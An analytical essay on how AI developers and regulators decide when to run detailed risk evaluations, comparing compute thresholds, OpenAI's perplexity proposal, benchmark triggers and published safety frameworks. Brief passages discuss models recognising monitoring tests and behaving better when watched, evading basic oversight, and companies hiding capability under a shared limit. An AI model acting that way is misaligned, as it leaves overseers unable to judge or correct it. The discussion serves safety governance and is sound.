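Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The policy doesn't define "significantly more capable" with a number, and Anthropic makes the judgement itself. An auditor with access to the company's measurements could have checked whether a model had passed the old rule's fourfold mark, but can now only assess whether the company's judgement was reasonable. The new wording does cover improvements from any source, including those that an estimate of effective compute would miss. A very large jump in capability would meet the test on any honest reading. A number would help most with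 a moderate improvement, when the release date is close and the company has a reason to call the change insignificant.

Reports on a fixed cycle have a different weakness in that they can lag behind a company's newest models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this view on 5 November, 16 weeks after that July date. The misalignment analysis in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had concentrated on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model codenamed Model 2. By November, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4, so anyone relying on the regular reports would have been reading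 about a model two generations old. The 30-day rule for internal models is meant to close this gap, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic determines that a new model poses significantly greater risks.

Google DeepMind has also moved away from its original rule. Under its 2026 framework, a model's size still counts as evidence of increased capability, but the sixfold multiple no longer determines when to run evaluations.

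### The dispute over compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for using training compute as a first filter. They say that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so potentially more dangerous, that developers can't easily evade the measure, and that outsiders can verify it. Because large training runs are expensive, a compute threshold also spares universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold only to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

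Sara Hooker is much more critical of compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Small recent models often outperform much larger, older ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concludes that the thresholds governments have adopted are likely to fail, and recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk.

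The two sides agree that training compute can't show whether a model is dangerous. They disagree about whether compute is a good enough measure for deciding which models get a detailed evaluation. That evaluation can clear a harmless model that the compute filter flagged, but it can't catch a dangerous one that the filter missed. Hooker's examples of small, capable models are therefore stronger evidence against a compute filter than any number of large, harmless models.

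Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that follow the main training run, because extra compute improved models more there at the time. A trigger based on an increase in raw compute over GPT-4.5 would therefore have missed GPT-5. A trigger based on effective compute might have missed it too, because Anthropic's 2025 definition compared pretrained models, before the post-training that made the difference. A detailed evaluation of a model like GPT-5 would then have depended on the elapsed-time trigger or a decision by the Responsible Scaling Officer.

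A fixed compute threshold handles this case better, since GPT-5 probably still used enough compute to cross the European one. Epoch also expected the reversal to be temporary, because OpenAI would eventually have reason to scale up its main training runs again. The episode therefore supports Heim and Koessler on using a low fixed threshold, but it also gives developers good reason not to rely on multiples of raw compute.

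Post-training also causes problems for fixed rules when one company modifies another's model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the modifier as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For L5, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could use a tenth of that for reinforcement learning in one narrow field, such as finding software flaws, and change what the model can do there without reaching the threshold.

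Training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses at run time. L5 uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations if it writes 1,000 tokens before it answers. Writing 100,000 tokens takes a hundred times as many operations and may let it solve problems that it otherwise couldn't. A user could also run it a thousand times and keep the best answer. The training total is the same in every case. Heim and Koessler's filter can still work if the evaluation that follows gives the model as much run-time compute as a realistic attacker could use. It fails if a model below the training-compute threshold becomes dangerous only with a large amount of run-time compute, because the filter doesn't trigger an evaluation.

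Distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's output, creates a more serious gap. If a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens written by L5, the training takes 9 × 10²³ operations. Even if the company adds the 4 × 10²⁴ operations L5 needed to write the text, the total is only about half the European threshold. Yet the small model may have gained much of L5's skill in the subjects the text covers. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

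Progress in methods has a similar effect over time. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of it to AI's own contribution to research. Outsiders will find the evidence hard to weigh, because METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. But if METR is right, capability is now rising faster than a count of operations would suggest.

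This makes it hard to choose a fixed compute threshold that stays appropriate. If efficiency triples every year, a developer can match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator who wants to cover every model with that level of ability would have to lower California's threshold roughly to the European one. But chips also become cheaper, so each year more companies can afford runs of any given size, and a lower threshold would cover many models that are far behind the best and probably harmless. A higher threshold would cover fewer models but miss the capable ones trained efficiently. To distinguish these from the probably harmless models, a regulator needs a second measure, taken from the finished model.

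## Prediction error as a trigger shared between companies

One candidate for that second measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. Developers already track it, because the main training run adjusts a model to predict text better. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the leading companies use it to set shared limits on AI development. But perplexity in its usual form can't be compared across companies, which a shared limit requires.

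### How perplexity works

A language model works through a text one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An evaluator takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next and calculates the negative of its natural logarithm. The result is close to zero if the model confidently expected the right token, and large if the token came as a surprise. The average over the whole text is the model's loss, in units called nats per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that average:

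loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = e^loss

N is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the correct ones. Suppose a text has four tokens and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22. Their average, the loss, is 1.15, and the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI reports the loss, which it calls log-perplexity.

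Loss falls smoothly because it drops whenever a model assigns a higher probability to the right token, even if the model would still almost always write something else. Raising that probability from 1 to 2 percent, for example, lowers the loss on that token by 0.69, an improvement that a pass-or-fail test wouldn't register. Over millions of tokens, such gains add up to a steady decline.

Abilities that need many correct steps in a row can appear much more suddenly. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 80 percent of the time will finish the task about 1 percent of the time. Raising its accuracy to 95 percent per step raises that rate to 36 percent.

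Measuring perplexity during training also takes little compute. L5 would need about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations to process a test text of ten million tokens, and the 10,000 chips that trained it could do this in about two seconds. Larkfield could check the score every hour and stop the run at a preset value. It would have to stop a little early, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters near the end of a run, and the loss then drops faster than the earlier curve suggests.

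### Why raw scores don't compare

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways. A model with longer tokens predicts more text at each step, so its loss per token is higher even if it predicts the text equally well. The table compares two invented models on the same text.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Average token length | 4 bytes | 5 bytes |
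| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Tokens in a million bytes of text | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Total loss on that text | 500,000 nats | 480,000 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model B has the worse perplexity but predicts the text better. The last row removes the effect of token length:

bits per byte = loss in nats per token ÷ (0.693 × bytes per token)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. The result also shows how far each model could compress the text. Model A could compress the million bytes to about 90,000 bytes, and Model B to about 87,000.

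Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, has suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte for this reason, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The problem can also affect comparisons within one company. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's published scores may not correct for the change. If the newer tokens are longer, the later models are better than their scores suggest.

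Companies can't meaningfully compare bits per byte if they test on different texts. Computer code is often more predictable than prose. A company that trains mostly on code will also do better on a code test than an equally capable rival that trains mostly on scientific papers.

Test text can also leak into the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that huge collections of internet text often contain benchmark questions, or close variants, so the scores of models trained on them increasingly reflect memory. Perplexity is just as vulnerable. If a model has memorised 5 percent of the test text and its loss on the rest is 0.80, its overall loss will be about 0.76. Under a shared limit, this would cause a false alarm because the model would look more capable than it is. But if the leak affected an older model used as the baseline, it would hide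 some of the progress made since.

### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for a shared measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He describes AI development as two stages. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, which produces abilities that are hard to foresee. They then draw out those abilities with prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If surprising abilities come mainly from the first stage, a measure of that stage should remain useful even as AI takes over more of the research. Benchmarks go out of date much faster. Modern benchmarks would be of little use for measuring GPT-2, and models had largely mastered the benchmarks of GPT-2's time by about GPT-4.

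OpenAI published scores for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. The table gives the values Pachocki discusses. The third column converts each score into the probability the model typically gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
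| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| The model that OpenAI began using on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

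Progress has been much faster this year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later rate, which is about the time Larkfield would need for four detailed evaluations in a row.

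The cause of the change is less clear. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. If the sample includes code that earlier OpenAI models wrote, later models from the same family may predict that code unusually well.

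Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before going past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour. He thinks agreement is urgent because AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doesn't expect monitoring to improve as quickly.

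OpenAI's chief scientist doesn't propose the 0.68–0.70 range as the first limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

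### What perplexity misses

The most serious limit that Pachocki concedes is that perplexity doesn't reflect what a model can do by reasoning. The test measures how well the model predicts a fixed text, one token at a time, with no chance to think first, but a model can solve much harder problems when it writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason well may therefore make it much more dangerous without lowering its perplexity.

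Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in prediction error between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. OpenAI's large gain on a capture-the-flag hacking exercise in 2025 came in the same period. GPT-4.5, a larger model, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. A perplexity trigger set between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 would therefore have flagged GPT-4.5 and missed the more capable GPT-5.2. A trigger based on raw compute has the same weakness, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 showed.

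One advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls when a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, even if the company uses no more compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, calls perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that evaluators care about. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Pachocki answers that lower scores have repeatedly brought new abilities, but he agrees that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. Mowshowitz questions how much of the connection is causal, since almost everything about these models improved over the same period.

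A developer therefore can't derive a perplexity limit from a threat model the way it can derive a biology threshold. Larkfield could work out that a novice needs help rescuing a failed cell culture and test for that, but it couldn't work out from a threat model that a model becomes dangerous at 0.72. It could only look at the scores of models it has already tested and set the limit somewhat below them, to leave a margin for abilities it didn't anticipate.

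Equal drops in the loss also don't represent equal progress. Some of the text is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows its minimum. If the minimum is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the error that a better model could remove. If it is 0.30, the same fall removes only 13 percent. Pachocki expects that as models approach the minimum, smaller drops will bring larger increases in ability. Evenly spaced limits would then allow larger and larger jumps in ability between safety checks.

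### The Altman and Brockman statement

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how far AI surpasses human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. Altman and Brockman favour basing these thresholds on perplexity, "used alongside other evaluations".

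The phrase leaves open whether developers would use perplexity as a trigger, so that reaching a certain score starts a detailed evaluation, or treat the score itself as a limit. Perplexity seems much better suited to starting an evaluation than to halting development, because GPT-4.5 ranked ahead of GPT-5.2 on it. "Other evaluations" could cover reasoning, but only if the agreement requires developers to respond when those tests show danger, even if perplexity hasn't changed.

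For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the test for proceeding to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably developers can tell what a model is doing, but they don't define it precisely enough to test. Larkfield might plant 200 acts of sabotage in the records of a model's work and require its monitoring system to catch at least 195, with few false alarms. The result would depend on how closely the planted sabotage resembled what a capable model would try.

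Monitoring may become less reliable just as developers need it to pass the test. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman explained that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models do more computation without writing it down. Pachocki also expects future models to recognise tests more often. A model that knows it is in a monitoring test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, so a high pass rate would be weaker evidence than it is now.

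The statement gives no number for any threshold and names nobody to enforce one. OpenAI had gone further on enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It suggested that an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, should inspect and audit any project above a certain capability or compute threshold. It also raised the possibility of limiting the growth of frontier capabilities to a set annual rate.

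In a post, Altman called the new proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). He had earlier suggested that discussing perplexity could advance the goals of the White House accord, in which companies agreed to establish safety standards. A common standard would also help OpenAI commercially. The company says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and a rule that bound its rivals would reduce that disadvantage in the next pause.

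### Amodei's alternative

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The outline has five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and limits on the pace of frontier development. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

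Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, but he doesn't choose a measure of capability. He would have a qualified agency set the thresholds, and the article gives no values for them. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. If a model crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

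Some of his triggers are events and need no score. A company would have to assess a model's risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and again before release. The start of a training run is hard to dispute. But his proposed waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve later ones would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and someone would have to decide what counts as significant. Anthropic's policy has the same difficulty with "significantly more capable".

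Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei would let authorities block internal training and use, as well as public release, under a clearly defined procedure. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could impose stricter rules in many areas. A company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

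OpenAI has not said who would enforce its measure. Amodei has described an enforcer without specifying a measure, so the two proposals could be combined. An agency with the powers Amodei describes could require companies to report a common perplexity score, use it to decide which models to examine, and base any decision to block a model on the fuller tests.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts that governments should have the power to block models, but he would rather pace development by limiting the compute that companies spend on AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that disputes over decisions to block models are probably unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He also thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. That is far longer than the American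 lead over China, so an agreement among American companies wouldn't be enough.

Others want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would still need a way to decide which systems it covered.

### Checking a shared score

Microsoft has already shown that companies can compare prediction error directly. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are comparable because the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. But Suleyman describes Microsoft's access to the sample as a special case and says the industry will need other test texts. Microsoft also reported its own result,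 so outsiders have to trust that none of OpenAI's code was in the training data.

A limit that companies have reason to evade needs stronger checks. Suppose Larkfield and four rivals agree to stop at 0.60 bits per byte until their monitoring improves. An independent body would have to write or collect the test text, keep it secret, and include several kinds of material so that no company gained a large advantage from its training data. It would also have to fix how much preceding text each model is given, because more context usually makes the next token easier to predict.

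The body would need to replace the text from time to time, because each use increases the risk of a leak. The new text might be slightly easier or harder to predict, so a score of 0.60 on the old text could correspond to 0.63 on the new one. The body could correct for this by testing several older models on both.

The body would also need access to the base model, which is the model after pretraining and before post-training. Customers usually can't see the full set of probabilities a commercial model assigns, and post-training changes those probabilities. Embedded evaluators could run the test inside each company, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. It could help to use a sealed computer, where the company loads the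 model, the evaluator loads the text, and only the final score comes out.

Larkfield might still submit an earlier, weaker version of its model while its researchers used the latest one. The evaluator could take a digital fingerprint of the submitted weights and check that the company's later products came from the same file. Records of chip use would also help, because a large amount of unexplained compute might indicate an undeclared model.

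Under a shared limit, companies would gain from making their models look weak, whereas on public leaderboards they want them to look capable. Larkfield could leave code like that in the test out of its training data, or alter the model's output to spread its probabilities too widely. An evaluator could then briefly train the model on text similar to the test. If this improved the score far more than it did for other companies' models, the evaluator would have reason to think that Larkfield had hidden some of the model's ability.

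Companies can start publishing their own scores without agreeing on a common one. Mowshowitz argues that changes in perplexity within one company's family of models matter most at first. Ajeya Cotra of METR hopes other companies will follow OpenAI's example, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin suspects METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contains equivalent figures. Anthropic may have legal reasons to wait, since Mowshowitz says the restrictions following its stock market flotation last until 14 December.

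A company could use its own series as a trigger by committing to a detailed evaluation after every drop of 0.03 in log-perplexity, measured on the same text with the same tokens. That would mean an evaluation about every ten weeks at the pace of OpenAI's recent models, compared with about every 16 months at the pace before 2026. Unlike on a fixed schedule, evaluations would automatically become more frequent when pretraining sped up. But under this rule, a company that had fully evaluated GPT-4 would have had little reason to evaluate GPT-5.2, so it would also need a test that it could run on the model after post-training.

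## Short automated tests as triggers

The usual quick test of a finished model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or programming tasks that a computer can grade. To turn a benchmark into a trigger, the developer chooses the tasks, tests earlier models and people on them for comparison, sets a threshold score, and decides whether a high score on one test is enough or high scores on several are needed.

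### Choosing the tasks

A trigger works best with tasks that any dangerous model could do, even if many harmless models can do them too. The detailed evaluation can correct the trigger's false alarms but not its misses.

Suppose a developer wants to screen 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The developer could use a basic task that every dangerous model can do, or a hard, realistic task that only dangerous models can do.

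| | Basic task | Hard task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Harmless models that pass | 45 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Detailed evaluations needed | 55 | 4 |
| Dangerous models missed | 0 | 6 |

Passing the hard task is stronger evidence of danger, since every model that passes it is dangerous, so the task belongs in the detailed evaluation. As a trigger, it would miss six dangerous models. Passing the basic task raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 to 18 percent, but every dangerous model passes it, so the developer can skip the detailed evaluation for the 45 models that fail.

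METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the best, gives two conditions for a task to provide strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Failing the task must make it very likely that the model lacks the ability, and the model must fail even when testers try as hard to get it to succeed as an attacker with the weights might. A quick test can meet the first condition but rarely meets the second, so a low score on it is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

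The first condition is also easy to get wrong, because tools or people can supply a missing skill. A model that can't write attack software from memory may still endanger a company if its attackers already have a toolkit and need help choosing targets. The test should therefore give the model the tools a realistic attacker would have, and leave out any step the attacker could easily do alone.

### Comparing models and people

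A score means little until the developer knows what other models and people get. METR's template lists reference scores beside each benchmark. These are its figures for two tests of biological laboratory skill:

| Test | GPT-4o | Later OpenAI model | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtocolQA: multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures | 57.4% | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench: finding mistakes in written procedures | 20% | 33% (o1) | 38.4% |

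A score of 40 percent would be far below expert level on ProtocolQA and slightly above it on BioLP-Bench. A developer that set the trigger at 40 percent for both tests would therefore get a very sensitive trigger on ProtocolQA and a nearly useless one on BioLP-Bench. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model can score about 25 percent by guessing.

The comparison is fair only if everyone takes the test in the same way. The models' ProtocolQA figures come from asking each question 32 times and taking the most common answer, while the BioLP-Bench figures come from a single attempt. Both later models also had safeguards in place. If they refused some questions, their scores understate their ability, and a trigger based on those scores would be a little too low. That errs on the side of safety but would cause extra false alarms.

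### Fixing the score

METR suggests that developers publish two scores for each dangerous capability. One is an early warning threshold, below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability. The other is a best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. Larkfield set these at 60 and 75. It might have chosen them by testing virologists, who averaged 78, and graduate students, who averaged 52. If a model has to know nearly as much as a virologist to coach a novice, 75 is a reasonable estimate for a dangerous model. The threshold of 60 is still well above the 48 that Larkfield's previous model scored.

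Chance also affects the result. With 300 questions, a score near 60 percent has a standard error of about 2.8 points. A model that would get 62 percent on an endless supply of similar questions has roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring below 60 on a given set of 300. With 1,200 questions, the chance falls to about one in 13. Larkfield could write more questions or let the trigger fire whenever 60 lies within the score's margin of error. It should choose before it sees the score.

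### One test or several

Suppose Larkfield has three tests for biology, each of which flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of harmless ones. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the results depend on how many must fire:

| Rule | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test alone | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 49% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 10% |
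| All three | 73% | 1% |

Requiring two of three would be better than a single test in both respects if the tests made independent mistakes, but real tests don't. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together as models improve, and a badly written prompt or frequent refusals can lower all three at once. If all three tests always made the same mistakes, they would do no better than one.

METR's template uses the "any one" rule, under which a model stays in the lightly regulated group only if it scores below the threshold on every benchmark. This seems right for a developer far behind the frontier, whose models will rarely reach a threshold. A developer at the frontier would see this happen much more often and could reasonably apply the rule separately within each field, so that a high score in hacking starts the cyber evaluation without taking up virologists' time.

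### General ability and dangerous skills

The template divides its benchmarks into two groups. Those for the general capability threshold test broad knowledge, mathematics and programming. Those for the pre-hazard thresholds are short tests in the dangerous fields: laboratory procedures for biology, finding software flaws for cyberattacks, and programming or machine learning tasks for AI research.

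General tests are cheap to run, and most developers publish their results, so a small company can quickly compare its model with one that others have already examined. The questions contain nothing hazardous. The tests may also give some warning of dangers that nobody has written a test for, because a model that improves greatly at reasoning will probably improve at some harmful tasks too.

Short automated tests can miss a model with a narrow skill. A small model trained on genetic sequences could be very good at designing proteins but score poorly in history and algebra. METR therefore adds that the lighter rules stop applying, whatever the model's scores, if its developer has specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

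General ability and dangerous skill can also change independently among ordinary chatbots. On eyeballvul, a test of finding real flaws in software, METR lists 14.1 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 13.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the latter is newer and generally better at programming. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a developer that had tracked only programming scores would have expected a clear rise.

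Short tests in the dangerous field measure the threat more directly than general tests do. OpenAI tests for sensitive information at five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release, including how to fix failed laboratory processes. Such tests take more work to write, need experts and secrecy, and cover only the routes to harm that their designers thought of. A developer is better off using general tests to notice a large change and specific ones to decide which evaluation to start.

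### How existing frameworks set their triggers

| Framework | Signal | Trigger value | What follows | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR template, general threshold | Benchmarks such as MMLU (exam questions) and HumanEval (programming) | Left blank for the developer; below the best models of early 2024 | Full evaluation; halt if the developer can't confirm adequate security within four weeks | An example draft, binding only if a developer adopts it |
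| METR template, pre-hazard thresholds | Short tests in biology, hacking and AI research | Left blank; well below experts and the reference models | As above | As above |
| Microsoft | Benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering | Signs of frontier capability, with no fixed score | Deeper capability assessment | Among the policies METR quoted in December 2025 |
| Magic | LiveCodeBench | Above 50% | Full system of dangerous-capability evaluations; halt if it isn't ready | Among the policies METR quoted in December 2025 |
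| OpenAI | Automated tests for each tracked danger | "Indicative thresholds" fixed in advance | Advisory group decides whether the model is over the threshold, under it, or needs a deep dive | 2025 text, applied in September 2026 and under revision |
| Google DeepMind | Early warning evaluations, expert assessments and other evidence | "Alert thresholds" set slightly before each critical level | Analysis of how close the model is, then a response plan | Version 3.1, April 2026 |

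Magic's policy is the only one of these with a public numerical threshold, so an outsider who knew the score could tell whether the company had to act. METR's template would allow the same once a developer had filled in the blanks, since it asks the developer to publish its scores with each release. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep more discretion, which lets them allow for flaws in a test but makes a breach hard to identify.

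Despite their name, Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations belong mainly to the detailed stage. They test a model against specific routes to harm and, according to the company, give the most direct evidence of whether the model has reached a threshold. The quick stage is a separate check for a material increase in capability, which the company typically runs after each new round of post-training. It may follow this check with lighter, automated versions of the early warning evaluations.

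In 2025 Google DeepMind described an alert threshold as a specific value for a set of evaluations. Under the 2026 text, the threshold can also draw on expert opinion. An alert can therefore rest on evidence that no benchmark captures, but an auditor has less to check.

OpenAI's arrangement is changing. The company first used its 2025 framework for the models o3 and o4-mini. Its advisory group reviewed the test results and found both models below the High level in every category. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said a framework to codify the new practices was in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. More decision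 points mean more occasions for a quick test.

### Earlier and more gradual signals

A single trigger divides models into those that need a closer look and those that don't. A developer can get earlier notice by marking several points on the way to a dangerous capability.

Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm, and has defined two so far. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing harm on that scale. The company then has to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before general release, but it doesn't need the formal safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) that a critical level requires.

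The other tracked level covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out their seriously undermining human control. In 2025 the company used almost the same words for a *critical* level, which it paired with automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. The response in the new text is more flexible. The company periodically assesses the risk and adds safeguards such as monitoring if the risk from internal use is unacceptable.

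Tracked levels are still capability thresholds, so finding out whether a model has reached one takes a detailed evaluation. The framework provides alert thresholds only for the critical levels. It has no tracked level for hacking or manipulation, so a model could reach the critical level in either field without first reaching a lower official level.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes a finer scale. A precursory capability is a smaller skill without which a model could not have the dangerous one. Apollo, which studies deception by AI systems, arranges these skills in zones that run from basic abilities to the point of unacceptable risk, and would attach a commitment to each. For Larkfield's biology threshold, the scale might look like this:

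| Skill | What Larkfield does when a model shows it |
| --- | --- |
| Explains a standard laboratory procedure correctly | Records the result |
| Works out from a written description why a procedure failed | Starts the detailed evaluation |
| Works it out from a novice's photographs | Prepares filters and tighter security |
| Adapts the procedure to the equipment the novice has | Applies them until the determination |

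This approach uses a series of necessary tasks instead of one. The series would show Larkfield how quickly its models were advancing, whereas a single trigger shows only that a model has reached it. Apollo also wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about each step as soon as they identify it, before release. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum broker an initial agreement on the steps so that warnings from different companies mean the same thing.

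The scale depends on models acquiring the skills in roughly the expected order. A model trained heavily on images might learn to read the photographs before it can follow a long written account, and a model that improves a lot between tests could advance three steps at once. Larkfield should therefore test every step each time and act on the highest one a model reaches, even if it failed an earlier one.

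In 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels from its framework, explaining that they had played no part in its work. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that every decent model would be at least Medium, but argues that the full set of levels made it easier to think about how dangerous a given model was. OpenAI is right that a level is of little use if nothing happens when a model reaches it, but that is at least as good a reason to attach an action to the lower levels, which Apollo proposes, as to delete them.

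### When a quick test understates a model

Quick tests usually involve less elicitation than detailed evaluations. An engineer may run the standard prompt once and record the score. If the model could have scored much higher with more elicitation, the trigger may not fire when it should.

Refusals can easily keep a capable model's score below the trigger. Suppose L5 would answer 66 percent of Larkfield's 300 questions correctly if it attempted them all, but it refuses 45 because they mention pathogens. If it gets 66 percent of the other 255 right, it scores 168 out of 300, or 56 percent. Larkfield's trigger is 60 percent, so the company would release L5 without the evaluation it needs.

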